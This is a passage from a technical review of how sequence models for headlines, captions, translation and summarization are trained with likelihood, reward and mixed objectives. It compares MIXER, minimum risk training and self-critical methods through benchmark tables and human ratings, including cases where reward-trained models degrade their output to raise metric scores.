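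Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, worked out the consequence for sequences of two symbols. Suppose half of all headlines are "markets fall" and half are "police march". If the model always reads its own first word during training, that word is unrelated to the reference headline. After "police", the target is "fall" half the time and "march" half the time, so the best model under this objective writes "police fall" as often as "police march". If training supplies the real first word half the time, "fall" still has a 25% probability after "police". Huszár suspected that scheduled sampling did well in practice because researchers stopped training before it converged.

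Some of the benefit may also come from noise. Bengio and colleagues found that caption BLEU rose by 0.4 points when they replaced reference words with random words from the vocabulary, compared with 1.8 points when they used the model's own words.

In the MIXER experiments, data as demonstrator achieved 2.4 of MIXER's 3.0-point gain on translation without using any reward. Most of MIXER's gain could therefore come from training on the model's own words, and optimizing BLEU may add little. On headlines, data as demonstrator lowered the score, so the reward looks much more important there.

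The researchers also proposed an alternative, end-to-end backpropagation, which feeds the decoder a blend of the most probable words from the previous step, weighted by their probabilities. Unlike the choice of a single word, the blend changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so the gradient can pass back through it. Training still maximizes the likelihood of each reference word. The method performed as well as likelihood training on translation but worse on the other two tasks.

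All the translation scores were low for the dataset. A well-tuned likelihood-trained model in *Towards Neural Phrase-based Machine Translation* (2017) scored 26.17 on the same test, also with greedy generation. That model had a different encoder and more elaborate attention, which lets the decoder focus on particular source words, so its score doesn't refute MIXER's gain over its own likelihood-trained model, though a stronger model might not gain as much.

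### Beam search narrows the lead

Ranzato and colleagues also tried beam search, which improved every method. On headlines and captions, no other method matched greedy MIXER, even with beam search. Greedy MIXER was also at least ten times faster than a likelihood-trained model with a beam of ten, because the amount of computation grows with the size of the beam.

Translation was the exception. *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization* (2016) gives exact figures for the same models, partly from private communication:

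| Translation model | Greedy | Beam of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 17.74 | 20.28 |
| Data as demonstrator | 20.12 | 22.40 |
| MIXER | 20.73 | 21.83 |

Beam search cuts MIXER's lead over likelihood training from 3.0 points to about 1.6, and data as demonstrator scores higher than both. Most translation researchers used beam search, so this test would have given them little reason to prefer MIXER to scheduled sampling.

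Beam search helped less after reward training, probably because reward training concentrates probability on fewer words and so leaves fewer good alternatives to find. Rennie and colleagues saw the same pattern in image captioning. Beam search raised their likelihood-trained model's CIDEr score from 90.9 to 94.0 but left the reward-trained model's score unchanged at 106.3. For one photograph of a boat, they also reported the probabilities that two ensembles gave their own top captions. These average about 0.29 per word after likelihood training and 0.82 after reward training.

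### A gain on ROUGE and a loss on BLEU

Ranzato and colleagues trained one headline model on ROUGE-2 and another on BLEU, then scored both on both:

| Headline model | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 13.01 | 8.16 |
| MIXER trained on ROUGE-2 | 16.22 | 5.80 |
| MIXER trained on BLEU | 15.1 | 9.32 |

Training on ROUGE-2 lowered the model's BLEU by more than a quarter. Training on BLEU raised both scores, and its ROUGE-2 gain was about two thirds as large as the gain from training on ROUGE-2 itself. Length may explain this, since extra words can only help ROUGE-2 and usually hurt BLEU, but the researchers did not report how long the headlines were.

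They concluded that it is important to train on the score used at test time. That is good advice for winning a benchmark, but the 16.22 in the table is not evidence of better headlines in general, because a second measure of the same headlines moved the other way. Without human ratings, the experiment can show that MIXER raises a chosen score on new sources, and by how much, but not which of the systems in the first two rows writes better headlines. Later studies of summaries and translations did use human judges.

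The sample headlines in the paper don't settle it either. MIXER's are often the most fluent of the four. For a story about an outbreak near Moscow, it wrote "russian official reports fourth bird flu", while the end-to-end model repeated "outbreak" three times in a row. But when Greece's prime minister warned of bankruptcy if the country did not take radical measures, MIXER's headline began "greece does not take radical measures", which turns the condition into a fact. For a story in which Catholic and Protestant youths attacked security forces in Belfast, its headline reads as if Catholics were the victims. Both headlines reuse wording from the source, which ROUGE-2 may well reward.

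### Whether the schedule was necessary

REINFORCE alone failed to train a model from random parameters, and so did the combined likelihood and REINFORCE loss without the gradual schedule. These failures show that a randomly initialized model needs something more than these losses to start learning. The same probably holds for other losses that judge a whole sequence, since *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization* used a quite different one and also failed from a random start.

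Ranzato and colleagues wrote that the gradual schedule was important on all their tasks, but they gave no scores for training without it, first on likelihood and then with REINFORCE applied to every word at once. Other researchers soon ran that experiment.

Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, used the same translation data, a similar model and the same kind of learned baseline, but without MIXER's schedule. Greedy BLEU rose from 19.33 to 20.92, slightly above MIXER's 20.73. But their likelihood model started 1.6 points higher, so the gain was about half of MIXER's. With beam search, there was no gain (21.46 before reward training and 21.35 after). This comparison can't rule out that the schedule helps on translation.

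The evidence against the schedule is better for captions, because Rennie and colleagues compared training with and without it in one system. They first used it, as Ranzato and colleagues had advised, but found that a likelihood-trained model did as well or better without it and trained faster. Their vocabulary had about 10,000 words, so there were as many choices at each step as in the MIXER experiments. Captions are short, though, and the case for a schedule should be stronger for long texts, where an early mistake affects many later words.

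Chatbot researchers borrowed MIXER's schedule a year later, and *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (2025) applies a similar one to large language models. In that paper, the model starts by continuing long openings from demonstrations, and the openings get shorter as training goes on.

### Rollouts in place of the schedule

In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (December 2016), Liu, Zhu and colleagues found MIXER very sensitive to the form of its schedule, the learning rate and the settings of the baseline model. They attributed this to MIXER giving every word in a sample the same reward, which, in their view, the gradual schedule was meant to compensate for.

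Suppose a model captions a photograph of a fire truck as "a red bus on a city street". Only "bus" is wrong, but MIXER applies the same low score to all seven words and relies on the baseline to sort them out. Liu and colleagues estimated a separate value for each word. After each one, their program has the current model finish the caption $K$ times and averages the scores:

$$Q(y_t)\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}r\big(y_1,\dots,y_t,\ \text{continuation}_k\big)$$

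These trial endings are called rollouts. If the endings after "a red" average 50 and those after "a red bus" average 30, the method attributes the drop to "bus". It still subtracts a learned baseline from each estimate. Because the rollouts need no gradients of their own, reward training took only about twice as long as likelihood training.

Liu and colleagues tested this on MSCOCO's official server. The reward was a weighted mixture of four caption scores, including BLEU and CIDEr, and all the models had the same design:

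| Training | CIDEr | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 94.7 | 29.4 |
| MIXER, original optimizer | 92.4 | 30.6 |
| MIXER, Adam | 99.1 | 31.7 |
| Rollouts | 101.3 | 33.2 |

MIXER's published code updated the model's parameters with plain gradient descent. Switching to Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, raised MIXER's CIDEr by 6.7 points, three times the remaining gap to rollouts. A good part of MIXER's apparent weakness therefore came from the choice of optimizer.

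Rollouts were nevertheless much easier to use. Liu and colleagues had to run MIXER ten times with different settings to get its best learning curve, while repeated runs with rollouts gave similar results. In the MIXER runs they plotted, however, they switched everything after the sixth word to reward training at once, and the whole caption soon afterwards, instead of advancing two words at a time as in the original schedule.

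Liu and colleagues removed MIXER's schedule and the likelihood loss that went with it, but they kept its most important part, which was training the decoder on likelihood before switching to reward. A randomly initialized decoder would have had to search among exponentially many captions.

Even with that starting point, a bad reward could degrade the text. Liu and colleagues also trained on SPICE, which compares captions by the objects, attributes and relations they mention. SPICE agreed well with human ratings of existing captions, but it largely ignores grammar. The trained model's caption for the fire truck included "with a bus on the street with a bus on the street". Averaging SPICE with CIDEr, a combination they named SPIDEr, removed most of the repetition.

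They then had people rate captions for 492 test images. The raters found 38% of the likelihood model's captions acceptable or better, and a significantly higher share of the reward-trained models' captions. The model trained on SPIDEr beat the one trained on the four-score mixture by four percentage points, even though it had scored lower on every official automatic measure.

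## Translation benchmarks: which mixture scores best

On the TED-talk data, beam search roughly halved MIXER's lead over likelihood training, and Bahdanau and colleagues matched MIXER's greedy score without using its training schedule. But these comparisons involved different networks as well as different training. Later studies kept the network and the data fixed and varied only how they combined likelihood and reward. Several replaced REINFORCE with minimum risk training, which researchers already used to tune older, non-neural translation systems.

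### Minimum risk training

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, applied the method to neural networks a month after MIXER appeared. For each source sentence, their program samples up to 100 different translations from the model and adds the human reference. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1 over this small set $S$:

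$$Q(y)=\frac{p(y)^{\beta}}{\sum_{y'\in S}p(y')^{\beta}}$$

Training minimizes the expected error under $Q$. The error is minus the sentence's BLEU score, so this is the same as maximizing the expected reward $\bar r=\sum_{y\in S}Q(y)\,r(y)$. Suppose three translations have rewards of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5, and $Q$ gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The expected reward is 0.71. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, it rises to 0.83. The gradient is

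$$\beta\sum_{y\in S}Q(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(y)$$

This looks like REINFORCE with $\bar r$ as the baseline. In the example, the first translation is 0.29 above the baseline and becomes more probable, while the other two are below it and become less probable. Edunov and colleagues list the practical differences. REINFORCE typically uses one sample per source, while minimum risk training compares several. The baseline in minimum risk training is the average over the set, so it doesn't require training a second model. Unlike MIXER's baseline, it is the same for every word in a translation.

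Including the reference also guarantees one good translation in every candidate set. This may be why Shen and colleagues described training from random parameters as possible but much slower, whereas REINFORCE failed to learn from a random start in the MIXER experiments. Shen and colleagues still started from a likelihood-trained model.

BLEU was highest with the exponent $\beta$ at 0.005 and fell sharply at 0.1. At 0.005, $Q$ gives every candidate about the same weight. A translation that is 485 million times as likely as another under the model is only 1.1 times as likely under $Q$.

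On five Chinese-to-English test sets, minimum risk training raised BLEU by 5.2 to 7.2 points. The gains were much smaller on English-to-French (29.88 to 31.30) and English-to-German (16.45 to 18.02). Shen and colleagues suggest that the difference arises partly because the Chinese test sets have four references per sentence.

Seven-point gains remained unusual. In *Greedy Search with Probabilistic N-gram Matching for Neural Machine Translation*, Shao, Feng and Chen (2018) reimplemented minimum risk training and REINFORCE for Chinese-to-English translation. Their likelihood-trained starting model had an average BLEU of 34.61. Minimum risk training raised it to 35.30 and REINFORCE to 35.16. These gains were about a tenth of the original one, and the two methods differed by only 0.14 points.

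### Five training procedures on one task

The most direct test of the mixtures is the November 2017 study by Edunov and colleagues. They trained a convolutional network on the TED-talk data from the MIXER experiments, IWSLT'14 German-to-English. A convolutional network processes a few neighbouring words at a time instead of reading the sentence in order. Their likelihood training used label smoothing, which moves a small part of the target probability from the reference word to the rest of the vocabulary to discourage the model from giving any word a probability close to 1.

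Label smoothing alone raised BLEU from 31.78 to 32.23. Even the lower score is more than 11 points above that of the MIXER paper's likelihood model with beam search. Over two years, better networks and data preparation had raised scores far more than training on any reward had.

The researchers then continued training in different ways. The reward loss was minimum risk training with five candidates per sentence, found by beam search, without the reference:

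| Training | Validation BLEU | Test BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only, with label smoothing | 33.11 | 32.21 |
| Reward only, from the likelihood-trained model | 33.55 | 32.45 |
| Random choice of loss for each example | 33.70 | 32.61 |
| Constrained choice of loss | 33.77 | 32.79 |
| Weighted sum | 33.91 | 32.85 |

The constrained version chooses the loss according to how well the model still predicts the reference. The weighted sum scored best, with weights of 0.3 on the likelihood loss and 0.7 on the reward loss, so $w$ is about 0.43. It beat reward alone by 0.40 points and likelihood alone by 0.64.

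Edunov and colleagues also replaced the expected-reward loss (minimum risk) with four other losses that compare whole sentences, each in a weighted sum with likelihood. With 16 candidates per sentence, these scored between 32.55 and 32.71 BLEU, against 32.84 for minimum risk. One of them, which only raises the probability of the candidate with the best BLEU relative to the others, achieved about three quarters of minimum risk's gain over likelihood training. The form of the reward loss therefore seems to matter little.

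The starting model mattered more than the likelihood term. When the weighted training began from a model trained without label smoothing, BLEU rose only from 31.74 to 32.07. Starting from a smoothed model gave a final score 0.78 points higher, nearly twice what the likelihood term added. The smoothed model began with part of that lead, but it also gained more from the second stage (0.64 points against 0.33). Edunov and colleagues think its less sharp probabilities make it a better starting point. This fits the REINFORCE formula, which gives improbable words almost no gradient.

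Generating new candidates during training was also important. Generating them only once, before the second stage, increased training throughput 26-fold but lowered BLEU to 32.44, about as low as the score without the likelihood term.

The gains were larger for weaker models. On a small recurrent network, minimum risk training raised BLEU from 23.93 to 26.68. On English-to-French translation, with 35.5 million sentence pairs, it added 0.37 BLEU points to one strong model and 0.20 to a stronger one.

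### The same question on Transformers

Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether reward training still helped on the Transformer, a newer network that uses attention to relate all the words in a sentence to one another. They used 4.5 million sentence pairs for English-to-German and 24 million for Chinese and English. They trained with REINFORCE, using BLEU as the reward, always started from the likelihood-trained model, and averaged at least five runs per setting.

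| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| Reward only, from the likelihood-trained model | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |
| Weighted sum, $w\approx0.43$ | 27.48 | 34.63 | 25.04 |

Reward training alone added 0.2 to 0.4 points. Wu and colleagues then tried likelihood weights of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with the remainder on the reward. These correspond to $w$ values of 0, 0.11, 0.43, 1, 2.3 and 9. The best weight was again 0.3, or $w\approx0.43$.

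The two studies' agreement on 0.3 may be a coincidence, since their losses are on different scales. This is partly because Wu and colleagues multiplied BLEU by the length of the reference. The sweep was also too coarse to locate the best $w$ precisely. The values tested on either side of 0.43 were 0.11 and 1, so the best could be well above or below 0.43.

Some of the usual refinements made almost no difference. For example, a learned baseline raised English-to-German BLEU only from 27.23 to 27.25. Wu and colleagues suspect that a Transformer's probabilities are already so concentrated that its samples vary little, leaving less noise for a baseline to remove.

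They also found that REINFORCE scored 0.2 to 0.3 points higher when trained on sampled translations than on translations from beam search, whereas Edunov and colleagues found beam search better for minimum risk training. The difference may come from the baseline. Minimum risk training compares the beam's candidates with each other, so even similar translations provide a signal. Without a baseline, REINFORCE on beam outputs mostly reinforces translations that the model already considers likely.

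In Wu and colleagues' Chinese-to-English experiments, extra text improved the score about three times as much as reward training did. They added Chinese and English sentences that had no human translation, paired with machine translations, and the score from likelihood training rose from 24.29 to 26.13. A mixed reward stage then raised it to 26.73. Stahlberg judges that reward training has trouble improving on strong recent systems that use such data. These results are slightly more favorable to reward training, since it still added 0.6.

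### Are the gains larger than the noise?

BLEU scores vary when the same system is retrained with a different random seed. In the main comparison of losses by Edunov and colleagues, the standard deviation over five runs was between 0.07 and 0.10. If the standard deviation of single runs is 0.10, that of the difference between two runs is about 0.14. The 0.40-point difference between the weighted sum and reward alone is therefore probably real. The 0.06-point difference between the weighted sum and the constrained rule could easily be chance, and the 0.24-point difference between the weighted sum and random choice is borderline.

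Scores varied more in other systems. In *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018), nine likelihood-trained copies of one recurrent model scored from 26.72 to 27.27 on the same German-to-English task, with a standard deviation of 0.20. A researcher who ran each method once could have reported a half-point gain that came only from random variation between runs. Tan and colleagues trained Transformers on this task five times with each method and got 31.99 ± 0.17 with likelihood and 32.23 ± 0.15 with self-critical reward training.

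Wu and colleagues published averages without standard deviations. If their runs also had a standard deviation of 0.20, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.13. On English-to-German, their 0.21-point gain from reward alone would then be weak evidence by itself, while the 0.46-point gain from the weighted sum would be fairly convincing. Adding the likelihood term contributed 0.25, 0.16 and 0.32 points on the three tasks. Each contribution is small, but all three are in the same direction, as is the result from Edunov and colleagues.

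These calculations cover only the randomness of training. A different set of test sentences would add more uncertainty.

### A lasting term or only a good start?

In both studies the reward-only model started from a likelihood-trained one, so the weighted sum's advantage of 0.16 to 0.40 BLEU over it came from keeping the likelihood term after that start. Reward alone still scored above likelihood alone, so a likelihood-trained start was enough to make reward training work on these benchmarks. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes the same recipe in a production system, with likelihood training until convergence and a mixed objective afterwards.

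Bahdanau and colleagues had found a larger effect in 2016, also on German-to-English. Their actor-critic method trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the reward that would follow from each possible next word. They also used the critic's estimates as a baseline for REINFORCE, and tried both methods with and without a likelihood term of $w=0.1$:

| Training | Greedy | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
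| Likelihood only | 25.82 | 27.56 |
| Actor-critic, reward only | 27.27 | 27.75 |
| Actor-critic, $w=0.1$ | 27.49 | 28.53 |
| REINFORCE with critic, reward only | 27.42 | 27.75 |
| REINFORCE with critic, $w=0.1$ | 27.7 | 28.3 |

The reward-only models also started from likelihood training. Adding the likelihood term raised scores by 0.2 to 0.3 points with greedy generation and by 0.55 to 0.78 with beam search. The difference probably has to do with peakiness, the concentration of probability on a few words. Bahdanau and colleagues saw reward training push the model towards giving one word all the probability, at which point the reward gradient vanishes. A likelihood term keeps some probability on other words, so further training and beam search can still use them.

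The gain could also come from reduced overfitting on the small dataset, but another result in the same paper suggests that this is not the full explanation. The likelihood term also reduced errors in all eight comparisons on a spelling-correction task with so much text that no example appeared twice.

Human text may not be the only source of this benefit. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* kept a small likelihood term to stop training from diverging and added a bonus for spreading probability over many outputs. The bonus raised average BLEU from 28.04 to 28.30.

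The sweeps also don't show that the weight should stay constant. The best method Tan and colleagues tested gradually shifts training from the reference towards the reward and the model's own words. It scored 33.35 ± 0.08, more than a point above both likelihood and self-critical training. They did not compare it with a fixed weighted sum, so the effect of the schedule can't be separated from that of the mixture.

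### Damage that BLEU does not measure

Edunov et al. and Wu et al. used BLEU as both the training reward and the test score for translation, so their results cannot reveal damage that BLEU does not measure. A model could learn to reverse who arrested whom, as in the Paris example, and still gain points. The reward-only rows in the tables above are therefore compatible with either better or worse translations. They may also understate the value of the likelihood term if it preserves something BLEU does not measure.

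Training on a different reward can go badly. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) started from a likelihood-trained English-to-German Transformer and used minimum risk training to maximize BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of a translation from the translation and a reference. The BLEURT score rose by 15%, while BLEU fell from 28.4 to practically zero.

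The model had learned to output a passage of clumsy German about a hotel's good location and helpful staff that scored highly on BLEURT against almost any reference. It scored 0.87 when the reference was "123". More than a third of the 3,003 test translations were this passage, in two versions that differed by one capital letter. The training data contained many hotel reviews, which probably made it easy for the model to find such sentences.

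Adding the likelihood loss prevented the collapse. The other scores suffered less as its share grew, and the best results came with $w$ at 0.67 or 1.5. Yan and colleagues also eliminated the repeated passages without any likelihood term by using a better reward, which combined BLEURT with BERTScore, a metric that matches individual words by meaning. With BLEU as the reward, the English-to-German model did not collapse, but its BLEU score never rose above its level before reward training.

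## Human ratings of summaries and translations

Readers can notice damage that BLEU and ROUGE miss. Two early studies had people rate the output of a likelihood-trained system with and without a later reward stage. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (September 2016) reported that a mixed objective did not change the ratings of French translations. In 2017, Paulus and colleagues found that a mixed objective produced the most readable news summaries.

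### A summarizer scored against itself

Paulus and colleagues worked mainly with CNN/Daily Mail, a dataset with about 287,000 training articles, each paired with the highlights published beside it on the news site. The articles average 632 words. Earlier summarizers often repeated phrases in summaries of several sentences. Their network had one attention mechanism that gave less weight to parts of the article it had already used heavily, and another that gave the decoder access to the words it had already generated. It could also copy words from the article.

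The network was first trained on likelihood. During this training, the decoder received its own previous word as input a quarter of the time, as in scheduled sampling. This already gave the likelihood model some protection against exposure bias, so later gains are harder to attribute to removing that bias.

From this starting point they trained one model on reward only and another on a mixed objective. The reward was ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that the output and the reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the baseline they used the self-critical method that Rennie and colleagues had introduced for captions. The program writes two summaries of each article, a sampled one $y^s$ and a greedy one $\hat y$, and scores both. The loss is

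$$L_{rl}=\big(r(\hat y)-r(y^s)\big)\sum_t\log p(y^s_t\mid y^s_1,\dots,y^s_{t-1},x)$$

Suppose the greedy summary scores 0.36. If a sampled summary scores 0.40, the bracket is −0.04, and training lowers the loss by raising the probability of every word in the sample. Training makes a sample that scores 0.30 less probable.

This baseline adjusts to the difficulty of each article and gets harder to beat as the model improves. But if the sampled summary is identical to the greedy one, the difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that article. This happens more often as the model concentrates its probability on fewer words.

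The mixed model used a weighted sum with $\gamma=0.9984$, so the likelihood weight $w$ is about 0.0016. In the example above, the reward loss gives each sampled word a weight of 0.04, which is 25 times the weight the likelihood loss gives each reference word. The likelihood loss could still have a large effect over many thousands of updates, because its updates always favour the human text, while the reward updates change sign from sample to sample and partly cancel.

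Here are the test scores:

| Training | CNN/Daily Mail ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | New York Times ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 44.26 | 27.43 | 40.41 |
| Reward only, from the likelihood-trained model | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 47.22 | 30.51 | 43.27 |
| Weighted sum, $w\approx0.0016$ | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 47.03 | 30.72 | 43.10 |

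The New York Times data contained about 589,000 training articles, with shorter and more freely worded summaries. Models trained on this data did not use the decoder's look-back mechanism, which had not improved their results.

Adding the likelihood term reduced the gain in ROUGE-L, the score used as the reward, by more than half on CNN/Daily Mail but by only 6% on the New York Times. On both datasets, the mixed model scored slightly higher than the reward-only model on ROUGE-2, which was not the reward. The reward-only model scored higher on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, so anyone comparing only those two scores would have chosen it.

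### What readers thought of the summaries

Paulus and colleagues picked 100 test articles from CNN/Daily Mail at random and showed raters the competing summaries side by side, without identifying which system produced each one. The first version of the paper, in May 2017, reported readability on a scale from 1 to 10. A revised version that November gave new figures from five raters per summary and added a score for relevance, meaning how well the summary captured the important parts of the article.

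| Training | Readability, May | Readability, November | Relevance, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 7.88 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only, from the likelihood-trained model | 5.43 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Weighted sum, $w\approx0.0016$ | 8.15 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The human-written summaries scored 9.85 for readability in May. All the systems scored lower in November, but the gaps between them hardly changed. Reward-only training scored about 2.5 points below likelihood training both times, and mixed training scored just under 0.3 points above it.

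One of the published examples is a report on Jenson Button, a racing driver whose car broke down before the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix. The reward-only summary opens with two good sentences, copied almost word for word from the article. It then breaks into fragments ("Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race.") and ends with the word "And" and some stray full stops. Its ROUGE-1 score is 50.0, against 44.0 for the mixed model's summary and 41.6 for the likelihood model's.

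The reward-only summary scores highly because its wording overlaps with the reference, which says that another driver, Hamilton, "out-qualified and finished ahead of" his team-mate Nico Rosberg. The summary breaks this into "Button has out-qualified" and "Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain". These fragments name the wrong driver, but eight of their words appear in the reference in the same order. The summary's final "And" also counts towards ROUGE-1, because the reference contains the word once.

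A short calculation suggests why such endings pay. Paulus and colleagues reported ROUGE as an F1 score, which for $m$ matching words, $c$ words in the output and $r$ words in the reference is

$$F_1=\frac{2m}{c+r}$$

Adding a word to a summary raises its F1 score, on average, whenever the chance that the word produces a new match is greater than $F_1/2$. If the reward was this score, a summary at 40 gains on average from any extra word with a better than 20% chance of matching. A stray "the" or "in" may well have that chance, and the score is the same whether or not the word belongs to a sentence.

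ROUGE-2 was an even worse reward. Models trained on it almost always generated text up to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

The mixed model's summary of the Button story is easier to read but still wrong, describing Button as "his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". In the likelihood model's summary, Button visits Azerbaijan "for the first time since 2013", although the article is about Azerbaijan getting its first race. Readability ratings do not measure factual accuracy, and a likelihood term would not necessarily prevent factual errors.

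### How far to trust the gaps

Paulus and colleagues gave no margins of error, but another paper from the same laboratory can be used to estimate them roughly. In *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues (2018) also had five people rate summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, and their 95% margins for readability were between 0.16 and 0.19 points. If each average has a margin of 0.17, the difference between two averages has a margin of about 0.24. The drop from 6.76 to 4.18 is more than ten times that margin, but the mixture's lead of 0.28 over likelihood training is only slightly larger than it.

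Even this may be too generous to the mixture, because five ratings of one summary give less information than single ratings of five summaries. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) collected crowd ratings of summaries from the same dataset. Fluency ratings had a variance of 0.26 between summaries and 0.32 between raters of the same summary. If the proportions are similar here, the margin of error should be about 1.7 times as wide as one that treats all 500 ratings as independent, and the gap of 0.28 could be due to chance. Comparing the systems on the same articles would narrow the margin again. The similar gap in May is some reassurance, but if both rounds used the same articles, any chance effect from the choice of articles would be present in both.

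Paulus and colleagues reported only one model for each method, so there is no margin of error for variation between training runs. They also reported only one mixing weight, so the ratings cannot show how readability changes with $w$, or whether 0.0016 is close to the point where the text starts to become unreadable. They did not have summaries from the New York Times data rated, although the reward-only and mixed models had nearly the same ROUGE there. Those two models might have been equally readable, or the reward-only model's summaries might have been as hard to read as they were on CNN/Daily Mail.

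The comparison is further complicated by a rule, applied to every model at test time, that no summary could contain the same three-word sequence twice, since human summaries almost never do. The rule hid repetition, a common form of degenerate text, from the raters. It may also have caused some of the broken endings. The rule was not applied during training, so if a model had learned to repeat a phrase because this increased its reward, the rule would have blocked the most likely continuation and forced a different one, perhaps in the middle of a sentence. Ratings of summaries generated without the rule would have separated the two effects.

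Another reason to doubt the ratings is that the raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. *SummEval* (2020), a collection of expert and crowd ratings for 16 neural summarizers, cites earlier evidence that non-experts can judge summaries very differently from experts. Its experts rated the CNN/Daily Mail reference summaries 3.26 for coherence, compared with 4.16 for the first three sentences of the article. Likelihood training teaches a model to reproduce those references, and ROUGE measures overlap with them, so doing well on either does not guarantee a summary that an expert would like.

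### Google's translations and the GLEU reward

Google's researchers trained one large recurrent network on 36 million English-French sentence pairs and another on 5 million English-German pairs. For French, likelihood training took about six days on 96 GPUs, and the mixed stage took about three more days.

Because BLEU can easily be zero for a single sentence, the reward was a variant named GLEU. GLEU compares all runs of one to four words in the output and the reference. The score is the smaller of precision (the share of the output's runs that match) and recall (the share of the reference's runs that match).

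The earlier reference "the police arrested two men in paris on friday" contains 30 such runs. The translation that reverses the arrest shares 17 of them, for a GLEU of 57 out of 100. The accurate paraphrase, in which officers detain a pair of men, shares 7 and scores 23, compared with zero under BLEU. The fragment "in paris on friday" has perfect precision but covers only 10 of the 30 runs, so it scores 33. GLEU still ranks the paraphrase last and the reversed arrest first.

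In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, the program drew 15 translations of each source sentence and used their average reward as the baseline. The mixing weight was 0.017. The paper gives training stability as the reason for the likelihood term and does not mention readability.

| Measure | Likelihood only | After the mixed stage |
|---|---|---|
| English–French BLEU, single models | 38.95 | 39.92 |
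| English–German BLEU, single models | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| English–French BLEU, ensemble | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| English–German BLEU, ensemble | 26.20 | 26.30 |
| English–French human rating, ensemble | 4.46 | 4.44 |

The single-model figures are averages over eight models, and each ensemble combines eight. For German, the mixed stage raised BLEU by about 0.4 on the development data, but the gain did not carry over to the test sentences.

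Raters fluent in English and French saw four French translations of each of 500 English sentences and scored each translation from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). One of the four came from an older phrase-based system, which averaged 3.87, and another came from human translators, who averaged 4.82.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* gives three possible reasons why the ratings did not improve: the sample was small, the BLEU gain was only 0.81 for the combined models, and BLEU may not match what readers value.

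In the same experiment, moving from the phrase-based system to the likelihood-trained ensemble raised BLEU by 3.35 and the human rating by 0.59, or about 0.18 per BLEU point. At that rate, a gain of 0.81 BLEU should raise the human rating by about 0.14. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3, which is a guess, the margin of error on the difference between two averages of 500 ratings would be about 0.16, so the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of the expected size. The first two reasons are therefore enough to explain the result, and the ratings are only weak evidence that the extra BLEU brought no improvement in quality.

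There is better evidence that the reward stage taught the model something Google could get more easily by adjusting its decoder. Beam search tends to prefer short translations, and Google's decoder corrected for this by adjusting scores for length and penalizing translations that left parts of the source untranslated. On the English-French development data, these two corrections raised the likelihood model's BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4 but the reward-trained model's only from 32.0 to 32.2, which cut the reward stage's advantage from 1.7 points to 0.8. The researchers thought reward training had already taught the model to cover the whole source sentence.

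The human ratings also have quirks. In one source sentence, a dog walker spots a missing woman. The phrase-based system's French version contains a grammatical mistake and, in the researchers' view, changes the meaning, yet it received a perfect 6. The likelihood-trained system's version, which mistranslated "dog walker" as "dog sled", received a 2. The researchers also warned that raters did not always fully understand the sentences.

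Google left the reward stage out of its experiments on production data because the ratings gave reason to doubt that the stage helped. Models trained with likelihood alone closed 58% to 87% of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators there, depending on the language pair.

### Why the two studies do not conflict

In the summarization study, the large difference in ratings was between the reward-only model and the other two. Google's translation study had no reward-only model. Both studies compared a mixed objective with likelihood training and found small differences. The mixed objective gained 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 10 in summarization and lost 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 6 in translation, and neither change is clearly different from zero. A reward-only version of Google's translator might also have lost several points, or it might have been fine.

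There are reasons to expect reinforcement training to damage translations less than summaries. Google's system translated single sentences, and nearly every word of a translation has to correspond to something in the source. A news summary can select from hundreds of words and has many acceptable forms, so a model has more freedom to include words that might match the reference. Summaries are also longer, and the example from Paulus and colleagues went wrong towards the end.

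The systems also differed in how much room they had to improve. Google's likelihood-trained ensemble scored within 0.36 points of the human translators. In the May ratings, the likelihood-trained summarizer scored almost 2 points below the human summaries. A modest benefit from mixed training would be easier to see in the summaries, even if the method worked equally well on both tasks.

### Later ratings of reward-trained summarizers

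*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) is the closest replication. It used the same dataset, ROUGE-L reward and self-critical baseline, but a different network. It also tested rewards based on question answering. A program blanks out a name in a sentence of the article, and a separate model predicts the name after reading only the summary. Summaries that make the name easier to predict receive a higher reward. One version weighted ROUGE-L and two question-answering scores equally. Another used weights fitted to the human ratings from Paulus and colleagues, in which ROUGE-L counted for less.

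Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 articles:

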